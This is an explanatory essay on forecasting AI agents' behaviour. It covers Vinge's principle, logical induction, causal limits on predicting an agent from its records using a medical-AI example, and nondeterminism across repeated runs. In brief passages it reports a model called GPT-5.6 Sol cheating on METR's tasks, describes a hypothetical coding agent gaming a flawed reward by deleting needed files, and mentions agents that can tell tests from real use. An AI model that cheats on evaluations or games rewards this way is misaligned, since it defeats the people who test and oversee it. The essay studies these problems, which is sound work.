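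Israeli and Goldenfeld's most striking case is Rule 110. The pattern 01010 can be present at the start, but the rule never produces it. This exclusion forecast is certain for all time, even though Rule 110 can run any program and there is no shortcut to predicting its detailed behaviour. But hardly anyone would want this forecast, and they themselves call the resulting description trivial. Some questions about an irreducible system can therefore be answered easily, but they may not be the important ones.

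Depending on the agent, a developer may therefore be able to forecast what will happen to the file in the repository, even if nobody can predict the agent's commands without running it. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that almost every cellular automaton has a simpler description if the blocks are large enough. Their argument assumes that only a cell's neighbours affect it. In a language model, a single word near the start of a long text can change what the model writes at the end, so the developer cannot count on larger blocks to make her agent simpler.

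## A chess program stronger than its makers

A forecaster can predict a result without following the steps that lead to it by grouping cells into blocks, or by asking what an agent is trying to achieve and how good it is at achieving it. The usual example of the second method is chess, where programs long ago became stronger than the people who write them. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Garry Kasparov recalls playing thirty-two chess computers at once in Hamburg in 1985 and winning every game. In 1997, as world champion, he lost a six-game match to IBM's Deep Blue, whose engineers were far too weak at chess to beat him themselves.

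### Surer of the result than of the move

Deep Blue's engineers could not have predicted its every move without help from a computer. An engineer who could do that would have been able to play Kasparov as well as Deep Blue did, by choosing the move she predicted it would make in each position. None of the engineers could play that well.

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, states that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. The principle is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

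Deep Blue's engineers knew that it would try to win, and they had good reason to think that it would often succeed. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how we become less confident about a program's next action, and more confident about where its actions will lead, as the program gets stronger. *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an everyday example. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict whether he will turn left or right at each junction, but you can be confident that you will arrive at the airport.

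Chess ratings put numbers on this confidence. In the system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal players each expect 0.5. A gap of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91, and a gap of 800 points gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. If you play a hundred games against a program rated 800 points above you, you can expect to collect about one point. You can't forecast the moves nearly as well. Even if you had a 50% chance of guessing each move, the chance of guessing forty in a row would be about one in a trillion.

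The second half of the asymmetry is less regular than the first. Yudkowsky expects Kasparov to beat an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G, but is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. He would guess the same move for both, the best one he can find. Once a player is far stronger than the forecaster, additional strength changes the predicted result but may not change the predicted next move.

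A rating is also only an estimate from past games, and people often become confident on less evidence. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, discussed Google DeepMind's Go program after it had won two games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. He focused on the program's apparent habit of winning games that had looked even to humans. It then lost the fourth game, and he added a note that the loss had partly invalidated the post. Two wins were weak evidence, since a player facing an equal opponent wins the first two games 25% of the time.

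### An opponent that moves at random

The moves of an opponent that plays at random are just as hard to predict. White has 20 legal first moves, and a forecaster who gives each a 5% probability will be perfectly calibrated and unable to do better. But she can be almost certain that this opponent will lose to anyone who plays sensibly.

Arbital has a subtler version of this comparison. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for every move it might make. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its move at random using your probabilities. You are as unsure about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but you should expect very different results. Suppose your list gives a total of 5% in each position to moves that lose the game, because you can't see that they lose. Over forty moves, RandomBlue has a 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%, chance of playing at least one of them.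 Deep Blue will usually detect that these moves lose and avoid them.

A surprising move also means something different from each program. If Deep Blue plays a move you gave a 1% chance, it has probably found something you missed, and you will probably do worse than you thought. The same move from RandomBlue is probably as bad as it looks.

In *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, a reader objects that coin tosses are also unpredictable one at a time but predictable in total. Out of 1,000 tosses, the share of heads will almost certainly be between 45% and 55%. This is true, and it shows that the combination is no sign of intelligence. But we forecast the total for coins by adding up the probabilities of single tosses. If we did the same with our probabilities for Deep Blue's moves, we would get RandomBlue's results. To forecast that Deep Blue will win, we also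 need to know that it chooses moves for their effect on the result.

### Where the principle fails

If a player in check has only one legal reply, a beginner can predict it. Much of a coding agent's work is similarly predictable. A forecaster doesn't have to be the better programmer to know that the agent will normally read a file before editing it. Vinge's principle is compatible with predicting most of a stronger agent's actions. A player who could guess 90% of Deep Blue's moves would still lose to it, because the other 10% would decide the game.

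Simple domains are another exception. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. However, according to the entry, every game runs on a computer in the real world, which is much more complicated than the game. A program that can affect something outside the game has options beyond the legal moves. GPT-5.6 Sol used such options when it cheated on METR's tasks.

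The predictor may also be able to run the program. A reader commenting on Arbital's entry about Vinge's principle points out that a person could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its calculations on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second. At one position a minute, day and night, a person would need 380 years to reproduce one second of its play. A second computer would do it in time, just as a copy of an AI agent can, and Arbital restricts the claim to people without such help. An engineer with a second Deep Blue can predict the first, but she can also use it to play equally well. The principle therefore concerns a bounded predictor, which has limited time, memory and information.

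An agent can also be unpredictable to people without being highly intelligent. According to Arbital, an AI may be less competent than a human overall and still surprise people, because it searches options that humans find hard to handle.

### The forecaster has to know the goal

You can predict that you will reach the airport because you know that your friend wants you to catch your flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get you there. If he secretly wanted you to stay another week, his knowledge of the city would give you no reason to expect to arrive.

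Deep Blue's engineers knew its goal because they had programmed it to look for winning positions. The developers of an AI agent know less about its goal, because they train a model by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, and nobody writes down the goal that results. They can try to infer it from what the agent does, but the same behaviour may fit several goals.

Suppose a developer is 80% sure that her agent is pursuing the result she wants, and assume she will not get that result if the agent is pursuing something else. If the agent achieves whatever it pursues 91% of the time, her chance of getting what she wants is 0.8 × 0.91, or 73%. If a better version succeeds 99% of the time, her chance rises to 79%. Greater skill cannot raise it above 80%, and if the agent is pursuing something she does not want, the better version is more likely to achieve it.

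A forecaster who doesn't know an agent's goal can still predict some of the means. In an example from Arbital, people find a huge, well-designed alien machine. They could guess from its superconducting cables that it moves electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity is for. This reasoning relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals call for the same intermediate steps. An agent pursuing almost any goal in a company's network will need access to files and computing power, so a forecaster can expect it to look for them, but can predict little about what it will do with them.

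### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned Vinge's principle into a proof about superintelligence. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
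2. Then she can make the same decisions.
3. So she is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Step 2 assumes that she makes her predictions in time and without a copy of the system. Step 3 requires her to predict all its decisions, in every domain, because predicting only that a superintelligence will draw at tic-tac-toe wouldn't make her as smart as it is. So the proof can establish at most that no unaided person will predict every decision correctly. She might still be right about 999 out of 1,000. The proof also doesn't identify which decisions she will get wrong, so it gives the owner of the repository no reason to think that the decision about the protected file is among them.

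Yampolskiy accepts part of this. He writes that unpredictability limits how good statistical predictions can be, but doesn't prevent them from being better than random. He doesn't calculate that limit, so his view still allows for very good forecasts of how often something will happen.

His remarks about goals are more troubling than the proof. He points out that people may know a system's goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better", and that any desirable state can come about in infinitely many ways, most of which are unsafe or have bad side effects. Your friend might get you to the airport by driving through every red light. A forecast that you would arrive would be correct, but it would omit the dangerous driving, which you most needed to know about.

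We can sometimes rule out an action without predicting what an agent will do instead, so Yampolskiy goes too far when he concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. He himself quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who suggests using the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities even after AI has become dominant. He also quotes the example that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals.

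Such forecasts depend on how well people know the domain. Chemistry is a good case because we understand why the reaction is impossible. Being unable to think of a way to do something is much weaker evidence that it can't be done. Arbital gives the example of showing people in the eleventh century a sketch of an air conditioner. They would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they lacked the facts that explain why it works. Similarly, an owner who has made a disk read-only may not know every way a capable agent could make it writable again.

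### Harder forecasts that must also be more precise

Some people who worry about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, argue that more capable systems are harder to predict and also have to be predicted more precisely. An agent chooses its actions using a model of its surroundings, and a more intelligent agent has a more accurate model. A person with a worse model can't work out what the agent will do, so she has to predict its goal instead. But training may produce a goal that differs slightly from the intended one. A more capable agent will pursue that goal more thoroughly, at the expense of whatever the goal leaves out, so predictions of its goal have to be more precise.

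The claim about models is doubtful as a general rule. A driver with an accurate map may be easier to predict than one with a bad map, because a passenger who looks up the fastest route can expect him to take it. The passenger needs to know only the relevant streets, even if the driver knows many more. A more intelligent agent will be harder to predict when its choice depends on facts the forecaster doesn't know.

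The claim about precision is stronger. Suppose a company rewards its coding agent for making repositories smaller. A weak agent deletes obvious duplicates, and the reward works well enough. A stronger agent finds and deletes every file that no other file refers to, including the settings the company needs once a year. The reward was flawed all along, but the flaw did no harm until the agent became good at finding such files. A developer can manage with a less precise forecast if she can stop the agent and correct it after a small mistake, but not if the first serious mistake is irreversible.

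### Probabilities for calculations nobody has run

A bounded predictor who can't work out Deep Blue's next move may still want to assign it a probability, although the program and the position already determine the move. This is called logical uncertainty, and ordinary probability theory doesn't allow it. The theory requires that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. The rules of arithmetic determine whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, so a perfectly consistent reasoner has to be as sure of the answer as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. A person who hasn't calculated the digit and gives a probability of 10% violates the theory, even though 10% is the sensible answer.

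In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) developed a weaker standard that a bounded predictor can meet. They imagine a market in mathematical sentences, including sentences about what a given program will output. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false, and the predictor sets the prices. A price of 30 cents means that the predictor gives the sentence a 30% probability and must buy and sell shares at that price. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes proofs one at a time.

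The traders are programs that see the prices each day and place orders. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day risks only what it spends before the proof appears, and then makes 50 cents a day indefinitely. Garrabrant and colleagues call this exploiting the market. Each day, they value a trader's holdings in every way that the proofs published so far allow. The trader exploits the market if these values have a lower bound but no upper bound.

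A trader can profit without knowing which sentences are true. If "the agent will delete the file" and "the agent will not delete the file" both cost 30 cents, she can buy both for 60 cents and be sure of a dollar. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid only when a proof appeared would estimate whether a sentence is provable. The actual method also counts the guaranteed value of holding a sentence and its opposite together, so their probabilities come to add up to 1 even if nobody can prove either.

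A predictor is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Without this restriction, a trader could calculate distant digits of π and bet on them, and no bounded predictor could avoid being exploited.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet this standard. Each day the program combines the strategies of a growing number of traders, limits how much each can lose, and looks for prices at which the combination can make almost no profit. The prices depend on the trades and the trades depend on the prices, which is the same circularity that arises when an agent reads a forecast and reacts to it. Continuity solves the problem here too, because each trader's trades must change gradually as prices change.

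### What the market guarantees, and when

In the long run, the price of every provable sentence approaches $1 and the price of every refutable one approaches $0. A simple search for proofs could achieve this too, but a logical inductor is also guaranteed to learn patterns long before the proofs are found, which is more useful. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes far longer for each new input. The inductor will eventually assign a high probability to the output being one of these three, even for inputs on which nobody has had time to run the program. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones.

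If no efficient method can find a pattern, the inductor learns the frequency instead. It eventually gives about 10% to the claim that a far-off digit of π is a 7, as long as such digits are hard to predict. The same would hold for an endless series of repositories if an agent at temperature zero deletes the protected file in 20% of them. If the deletions look random to every efficient method, the price approaches 20%, Anna's forecast. If a quick check of the run's length separates the risky cases from the safe ones, a trader could profit from it until the prices reflect the difference, as Ben's forecasts did.

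Calibration is harder to guarantee. Imagine that one far-off digit of π determines the truth of a billion sentences in a row. A predictor who can't calculate the digit should give each sentence a 50% chance, but the sentences will be either all true or all false, so her record will look terrible even though her forecasts were sensible. The inductor is guaranteed to be calibrated in the long run only where the share of true sentences converges or where it learns the earlier answers before making later forecasts.

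All these guarantees are about the long run. The prices for a given pattern eventually stay within any chosen margin of error, but the theorems don't limit how long this takes. An inductor could set nonsensical prices for its first million days and still meet the standard, because a trader can make only a limited profit in that time.

No one can add a general deadline either. Suppose a formula gave, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1. We could then determine whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching the price. If a proof exists, the search will find it. If none exists, the price settles below $1, so it will eventually miss one of the formula's deadlines, which shows that there is no proof. But no procedure can do this for every sentence, for the same reason that no program can solve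 the halting problem.

Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not for practical use. Their algorithm is extremely slow, and nobody can direct it to a single question, such as what will happen to a particular file on Thursday. But the algorithm shows that 20% can be a reasonable probability for something a computation has already settled. To find out whether 20% is a good forecast for her own agent today, a developer still has to score such forecasts against actual runs.

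## A medical AI in a situation nobody has observed

A forecaster who knows an agent's goal can still be badly wrong about what it will do, because the agent acts on its own picture of the world. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a pizza delivery drone. If the drone's map wrongly marks a highway as a customer's address, it will leave the pizza among moving cars. The drone may have a perfect record until that customer places an order.

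A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which people observed an agent and those in which it will act. The shift may be mild, such as a gradual change in what users ask for, and developers can measure its effect on a forecast after release. Forecasting is harder in a situation nobody has observed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an observer may be unable to rule out any of an agent's options in such a situation. This holds even if she knows the agent's goal, has unlimited records, and can assume that the agent always chooses what is best according to its own picture of the world.

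### Causal models and interventions

Bellot and colleagues describe the agent's picture of the world as a structural causal model. This is a list of equations, each giving one variable's value in terms of other variables and hidden factors. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a fixed value. The notation do(Z = 1) means that something outside the system sets Z to 1, whatever its value would otherwise have been.

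Interventions matter because a record of what usually happens may not show their effects. A barometer regularly falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down by hand doesn't cause one. The equation for the storm includes the air pressure but not the needle's position.

The agent's beliefs are the probabilities that follow from its model. The word "belief" doesn't imply anything about what goes on inside the agent. A bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, and this description helps people predict the bear's behaviour even if it has no such thought.

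The main assumption is that the agent is grounded in the environment where people observed it. An agent is grounded if, for every decision d it could take there, its model gives the true probabilities for all the observed variables V. In symbols, P̂_d(V) = P_d(V), where P_d is the true probability distribution after decision d and P̂_d is the agent's. The assumption may be reasonable for an agent that learned by trial and error in that environment, but it does not specify what the agent believes about other environments.

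### Two models that fit every observation

A hypothetical medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to help as many patients as possible recover. Recovery also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which is high or low, and on a hidden state that sums up things like fitness and attitudes to health. There are five equally likely hidden states, and the observer never sees which one a patient is in.

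The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone who takes it high blood pressure. The AI knows about this effect, but it has never treated anyone on the drug. Which treatment will it choose?

The table shows two models that the AI might have. A 1 means that the patient recovers.

| Hidden state | Usual blood pressure | Usual: treatment 0 | Usual: treatment 1 | Model A with second drug: 0 | Model A with second drug: 1 | Model B with second drug: 0 | Model B with second drug: 1 |
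|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Low | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Low | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | High | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share who recover | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The two models make the same predictions about everything that happens without the second drug, so both fit every observation. With the second drug, an AI with model A expects 20% of patients to recover on treatment 0 and 80% on treatment 1, so it prescribes treatment 1. An AI with model B expects 80% to recover on treatment 0 and 40% on treatment 1, so it prescribes treatment 0.

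Looking only at patients whose blood pressure was high without the second drug may mislead an observer about which treatment to choose. These patients are in states 1 and 4. All of them recovered on treatment 1 and only half on treatment 0, which makes treatment 1 look better for anyone with high blood pressure. But the second drug also raises the blood pressure of people in states 2, 3 and 5. Nobody has seen these people with high blood pressure, and whatever usually keeps it low may also change how they respond to treatment.

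Records of another million patients without the second drug wouldn't distinguish the two models, because both predict the same records. Two competent AIs could therefore have identical histories and prescribe opposite treatments on their first day with the new patients.

### When an option can be ruled out

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can prove that there is at least one option it will not take, which is an exclusion forecast made with certainty. They call it strongly predictable if she can rule out every option but one, which is an action forecast made with certainty. With only two treatments, ruling out one leaves the other, so the two kinds of predictability are the same.

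To rule out a decision a, the observer has to find an alternative b that is better in every model the agent might have. Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for doing this when an intervention sets a variable to the value z. Let Y be the utility, scaled from 0 to 1, and let c be the context, meaning what the agent knows about the case when it decides. The observer can rule out a if and only if, for some b,

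E_b[Y | c, z] P_b(c, z) / (P_b(c, z) + 1 − P_b(z)) > (E_a[Y | c, z] P_a(c, z) + 1 − P_a(z)) / (P_a(c, z) + 1 − P_a(z))

Across all models that fit the observations, the left side is the worst result b could have, and the right side is the best result a could have. All the terms come from the records. P_b(z) is the share of cases with decision b in which the variable already had the value z, and E_b[Y | c, z] is the average utility in such cases with context c.

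The condition is much simpler if the agent knows nothing about the individual patient. Both denominators are then 1, and the observer can work out the range for each treatment as follows:

1. Without the second drug, 40% of patients have high blood pressure. The second drug changes nothing for them, so the records show how they will respond.
2. On treatment 0, patients with high blood pressure who recover make up 20% of all patients. On treatment 1, they make up 40%.
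3. The other 60% of patients have low blood pressure. In some models they all recover once it is high, and in others none do.
4. So the AI may expect anything from 20% to 80% of patients to recover on treatment 0, and anything from 40% to 100% on treatment 1.

The smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The smallest possible advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1 is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Both are negative, so the AI may prefer either treatment and is not even weakly predictable.

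Without any records, the advantage of treatment 1 could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The records narrow this range to between −0.4 and 0.8. The theorem gives no probabilities for the different models, so the fact that two thirds of the narrower range is positive doesn't mean that the AI will choose treatment 1 with a probability of two thirds. An observer who thinks model A more plausible than model B can still give a probability, but it will depend on her judgement of the models as well as on the records.

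The range for each treatment is as wide as the share of patients with low blood pressure, so the AI would become more predictable if high blood pressure were more common. Suppose the recovery rates among patients with high blood pressure stay at 100% and 50%, and let q be their share of all patients. Treatment 0 is ruled out if

q > 0.5q + 1 − q

which means that q must be above two thirds. Even if treatment 1 cured everyone with high blood pressure and treatment 0 cured nobody, q would have to be above one half. More generally, if the agent's decision doesn't affect the variable in question, records from one environment can rule out an option only if the new condition was already present in most cases.

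The condition is even harder to meet when the agent knows more about the patient. Suppose 95% of patients have high blood pressure, and the observer wants a forecast for the 4% of all patients with a fast pulse. The theorem doesn't let her rule out either treatment for this group, because the second drug might give a fast pulse to the 5% without high blood pressure, about whom she knows nothing. She could do better for groups defined by age if she can assume that no drug changes a patient's age.

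The other extreme is a condition that never occurred in the records. P(z) is then zero, and every option could turn out perfectly or terribly. Evaluation awareness can put developers in this position, because if all the runs they observed were tests, they have no records in which z is "this is real use".

### Vaguer shifts and more environments

The second drug's effect is known precisely, but often an agent learns only that something about its environment has changed, for example that it will work in another hospital where blood pressure has different causes. Bellot and colleagues prove that if nothing is known about how the environment has changed, no records can rule out any option. Suppose the change gives every patient the opposite blood pressure. The records don't show how any of them would then respond, so the AI may believe that treatment 1 would now fail everyone and treatment 0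 would cure everyone, or the reverse.

Some information about the new environment helps with prediction. In another version of the example, the AI moves to older patients, 90% of whom have high blood pressure. For a patient with high blood pressure, the theorem then guarantees that the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is at least −0.55, but only that the advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1 is at least −1. The result gives only a sufficient condition for predictability, so an agent may be predictable even when the formula doesn't establish this.

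Records from more environments never make the bounds worse and often improve them, provided the agent is grounded in each environment. Suppose a new clinic will hold both blood pressure and diet at set values, and only 30% of patients in the original records have that combination. The range for each treatment is 70 percentage points wide. If the agent has also worked in a hospital that gives everyone the same diet as the clinic, and 60% of patients there have the clinic's set blood pressure, the range shrinks to 40 points. The observer can also take the best lower limit for one treatment from one hospital and the best upper limit for the other treatment from another.

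### What the agent believes about fairness and harm

People may want to know not only what an AI will decide but also whether it considers its decisions fair or harmful. On one common definition, a decision is fair to a person if her expected outcome would have been the same had she belonged to a different group, such as the other sex. An AI intends to be fair in this sense if the two expected outcomes are equal in its own model.

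The AI's behaviour doesn't reveal how it thinks patients would have fared in a different group. Suppose 60% of the patients in one group recover. In the AI's model, anywhere from 0% to 100% of those same patients might have recovered if they had belonged to the other group, because nobody ever observes the same person in both. Belonging to the other group could therefore change their recovery rate by anything from −60 to +40 percentage points. Whatever the observed recovery rate, this range is 100 points wide and includes zero, so an observer can never establish that the AI intends to be unfair, or that it is close to fair.

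Bellot and colleagues define a treatment as harming a patient if she would have been better off with some baseline treatment. Among patients with low blood pressure who don't take the second drug, one third recover on treatment 0 and one third on treatment 1. Treatment 1 harms nobody if these are the same people, and one patient in three if they are different people, as they are in the table. The AI may believe either, but it can't believe that treatment 1 harms half of these patients.

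According to the paper's introduction, behaviour alone cannot reveal an AI's view of either fairness or harm. This is right about fairness as defined above but too pessimistic about harm, since the observer can find upper and lower limits for it. She can also find limits for a weaker definition of fairness, which compares the groups while an intervention holds everything else about the person constant.

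### What happens when the assumptions fail

Real agents don't have perfect knowledge of their training environment, and their goals may differ from the ones their developers measured. Bellot and colleagues recalculated the medical example with weaker assumptions. The table lists the smallest advantage that each treatment might have over the other. We can be certain that the AI will choose a treatment only if that treatment's figure is above zero.

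| What the observer assumes | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding, known goal, known intervention | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's probabilities are wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a related goal, with 90% agreement when a patient is healthy | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The AI pursues an unknown goal | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, no event's probability can be wrong by more than 0.1, under a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. The figures come from a random sample of models within that distance. An exact calculation gives slightly worse limits of −0.6 and −0.9. An agent with imperfect knowledge is therefore harder to predict, though only modestly so in this example.

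A mistaken view of the AI's goal can undermine the observer's predictions more. In the third row, the AI has its own concept of health. When the hospital's test indicates that a patient is healthy, there is at least a 90% chance that the patient is also healthy by the AI's concept. The observer can still calculate limits without knowing how the two concepts relate in the new situation. But if she knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the measured one, she can't calculate any useful limits.

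There is some encouraging evidence that an agent's goals can be inferred from its behaviour. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports an attempt to infer the values of language model agents from more than 1.5 million sequences of their actions, using 36 behavioural profiles. The classifiers identified the agents' motivations with 98–100% accuracy, but the best of them identified the agents' "belief systems" only 34% of the time. These were moral outlooks, such as "Lawful Neutral", rather than models of cause and effect. Recognising one of a set of known motivations is also much easier than discovering a goal that nobody has thought of.

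If the agent doesn't always choose the best option, the limits on its beliefs don't change, but the observer can rule out an option only when an alternative is better by a larger margin. For example, if the agent may overlook a difference of 0.1, she has to show that the alternative is better by more than 0.1.

The theorems also require records of every option. An AI that always prescribes treatment 1 produces no records of treatment 0. If the AI is grounded, the observer can use data from an ordinary clinical trial instead, because a grounded AI has an accurate model of both treatments' effects. The limits she calculates are then the same for every grounded AI with that goal.

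Bellot and colleagues acknowledge further limits on their results. They assume unlimited data, so small samples add error. They also exclude feedback between variables, which makes the method awkward to apply to an agent that acts, looks at the result and acts again. Some developers train an agent never to take certain actions, however useful they seem. The theorems don't cover such an agent, though it may be easier to predict if the training works.

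### Looking for evidence beyond the records

The observer in the medical example is missing one piece of information, how the AI expects people in states 2, 3 and 5 to respond once their blood pressure is high. Bellot and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to this kind of ignorance about the agent's internal mechanisms. If the observer could read the AI's model and found that it was model A, she could confidently predict that the AI would choose treatment 1.

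Partial knowledge of the AI's model could be enough to predict its choice. Suppose she learns that the AI assumes no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. It will then expect patients on the second drug to respond like those whose blood pressure was high without it, who recovered 100% of the time on treatment 1 and 50% on treatment 0. She can therefore be certain that it will choose treatment 1, even though its assumption may be false.

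Some evidence suggests that such knowledge can be obtained. Researchers trained a language model on written descriptions of moves in the board game Othello and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board, which it used to predict legal moves in new positions. But a hospital is far more complex than an Othello board. According to Levine, even the engineers who design today's AI systems often can't understand how the systems reach a result, except by reading the text the systems write while reasoning.

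The observer can also learn about the model by experiment. She could describe a patient on the second drug to the AI and see what it prescribes. This is easy for one situation, but she can't test every situation in advance. Levine explains that, by a theorem Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had proved earlier, an agent's responses to many different interventions identify its causal model. The identification is exact when the agent always makes the best possible choice. The observer could then use the model to predict the AI's choices in situations she hasn't tested.

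Later work extends this idea to agents that act over many steps. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) starts from an earlier theorem about agents that can achieve every goal up to depth n, where depth measures how much planning a goal requires. The theorem shows how to calculate an approximate model of the environment from such an agent's choices, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Halving the error therefore takes goals four times as deep. The new paper shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

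All this depends on the agent being good at what the observer asks of it. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent performs badly on some goals, one can construct a false model in which the same behaviour looks competent. Without an independent check, an observer may recover a model that "merely rationalizes the observed behavior". The paper also notes that general agents are typically close to optimal only at certain critical steps, and proposes certifying their models for those steps alone. An observer could then trust the recovered model at a step where the agent must be right to succeed, but not at one where a mistake would have little effect on the outcome.

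An observer can know an agent's model and decision rule well enough to predict every action it will take, and still not know how much it would gain if its model were corrected. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) describes an agent that has three actions but only considers the first two. Its model wrongly implies that neither will earn a reward, so it always takes the first. Suppose the reward is worth 100, the third action always earns it, and the second would earn it 70% of the time. A correct model would lead the agent to take the second action and gain 70 on average, so 70 of the loss comes from the faulty model and 30 from never considering the third action. The observer can't work out this split, because the agent never tries the second action and so never shows how often that action earns the reward.

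## One agent run many times on the same task

The medical AI was hard to predict because nobody had seen it treat patients on the second drug. Repeating an identical task removes that difficulty. Suppose the developer runs her coding agent on a copy of the repository on Monday, and it keeps the protected file. On Tuesday she gives the same agent the same instruction and a fresh copy. Monday's run is probably the best evidence she could have about Tuesday's, but the agent may still delete the file. How well she can predict Tuesday's run from Monday's depends on what differs between the two days and how much those differences grow during the run.

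### Three things that change between runs

The most familiar source of variation between runs is sampling, which a temperature of zero removes. Even then, an agent on shared servers usually doesn't repeat itself exactly.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and reported the results in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

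The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. For example, a program that adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20 gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10^20 from itself before adding 0.1. The researchers got 102 different sums by shuffling the order of eight numbers.

A model's calculations can vary between runs because the server processes requests in groups, called batches, whose size depends on how many other people are using it. The software splits long sums differently for large and small batches, which can change the rounding. This usually has no effect, because the leading token is far enough ahead, but when two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can decide which one the model writes. Many engineers had blamed the chips, whose parallel parts can finish in an unpredictable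 order, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, the results were identical to the last digit.

According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number of chips and their version also affect the output. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, because a tiny difference in an early token can lead to a different chain. So an engineer who wants to predict her agent by running an exact copy needs the same weights, seed and type of hardware, and also has to control the batches or use software whose results don't depend on them.

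Some software adds the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and with it all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. A test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with this software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34%. The software it describes lets users set a seed for each request, so they can repeat runs at higher temperatures too.

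A changing environment is harder to control. A web page may load late or a program may show an unexpected message, so even a repeatable model receives different text. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) used the OSWorld benchmark to test agents that operate an ordinary desktop computer. Three open models ran at temperature zero, with software that makes their output independent of the batch. If nothing else had varied, each agent would have solved a task in all three runs or in none. But the agent based on a Qwen model succeeded in 29% of its runs and solved only 17% of the tasks all three times. Something outside the model, presumably the desktop, must have differed between runs.

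Removing the randomness did not reliably help either. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18% for one agent and from 15% to 20.5% for another, but it fell from 22% to 17% for the Qwen agent. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that randomness can help an agent adapt to small changes in its environment.

### How a small difference grows

If an agent stays on a given path with a probability of 0.99 at each step, the probability that it is still on the path after n steps is 0.99^n, which is 37% after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. Even with a probability of 0.999 at each step, it falls to 61% after 500. The Feynman texts were all identical for the first 102 tokens, but the most common full text made up only 7.8% of them. A model that followed that text with a probability of about 99.7% at each of the remaining 898 tokens would produce the same drop.

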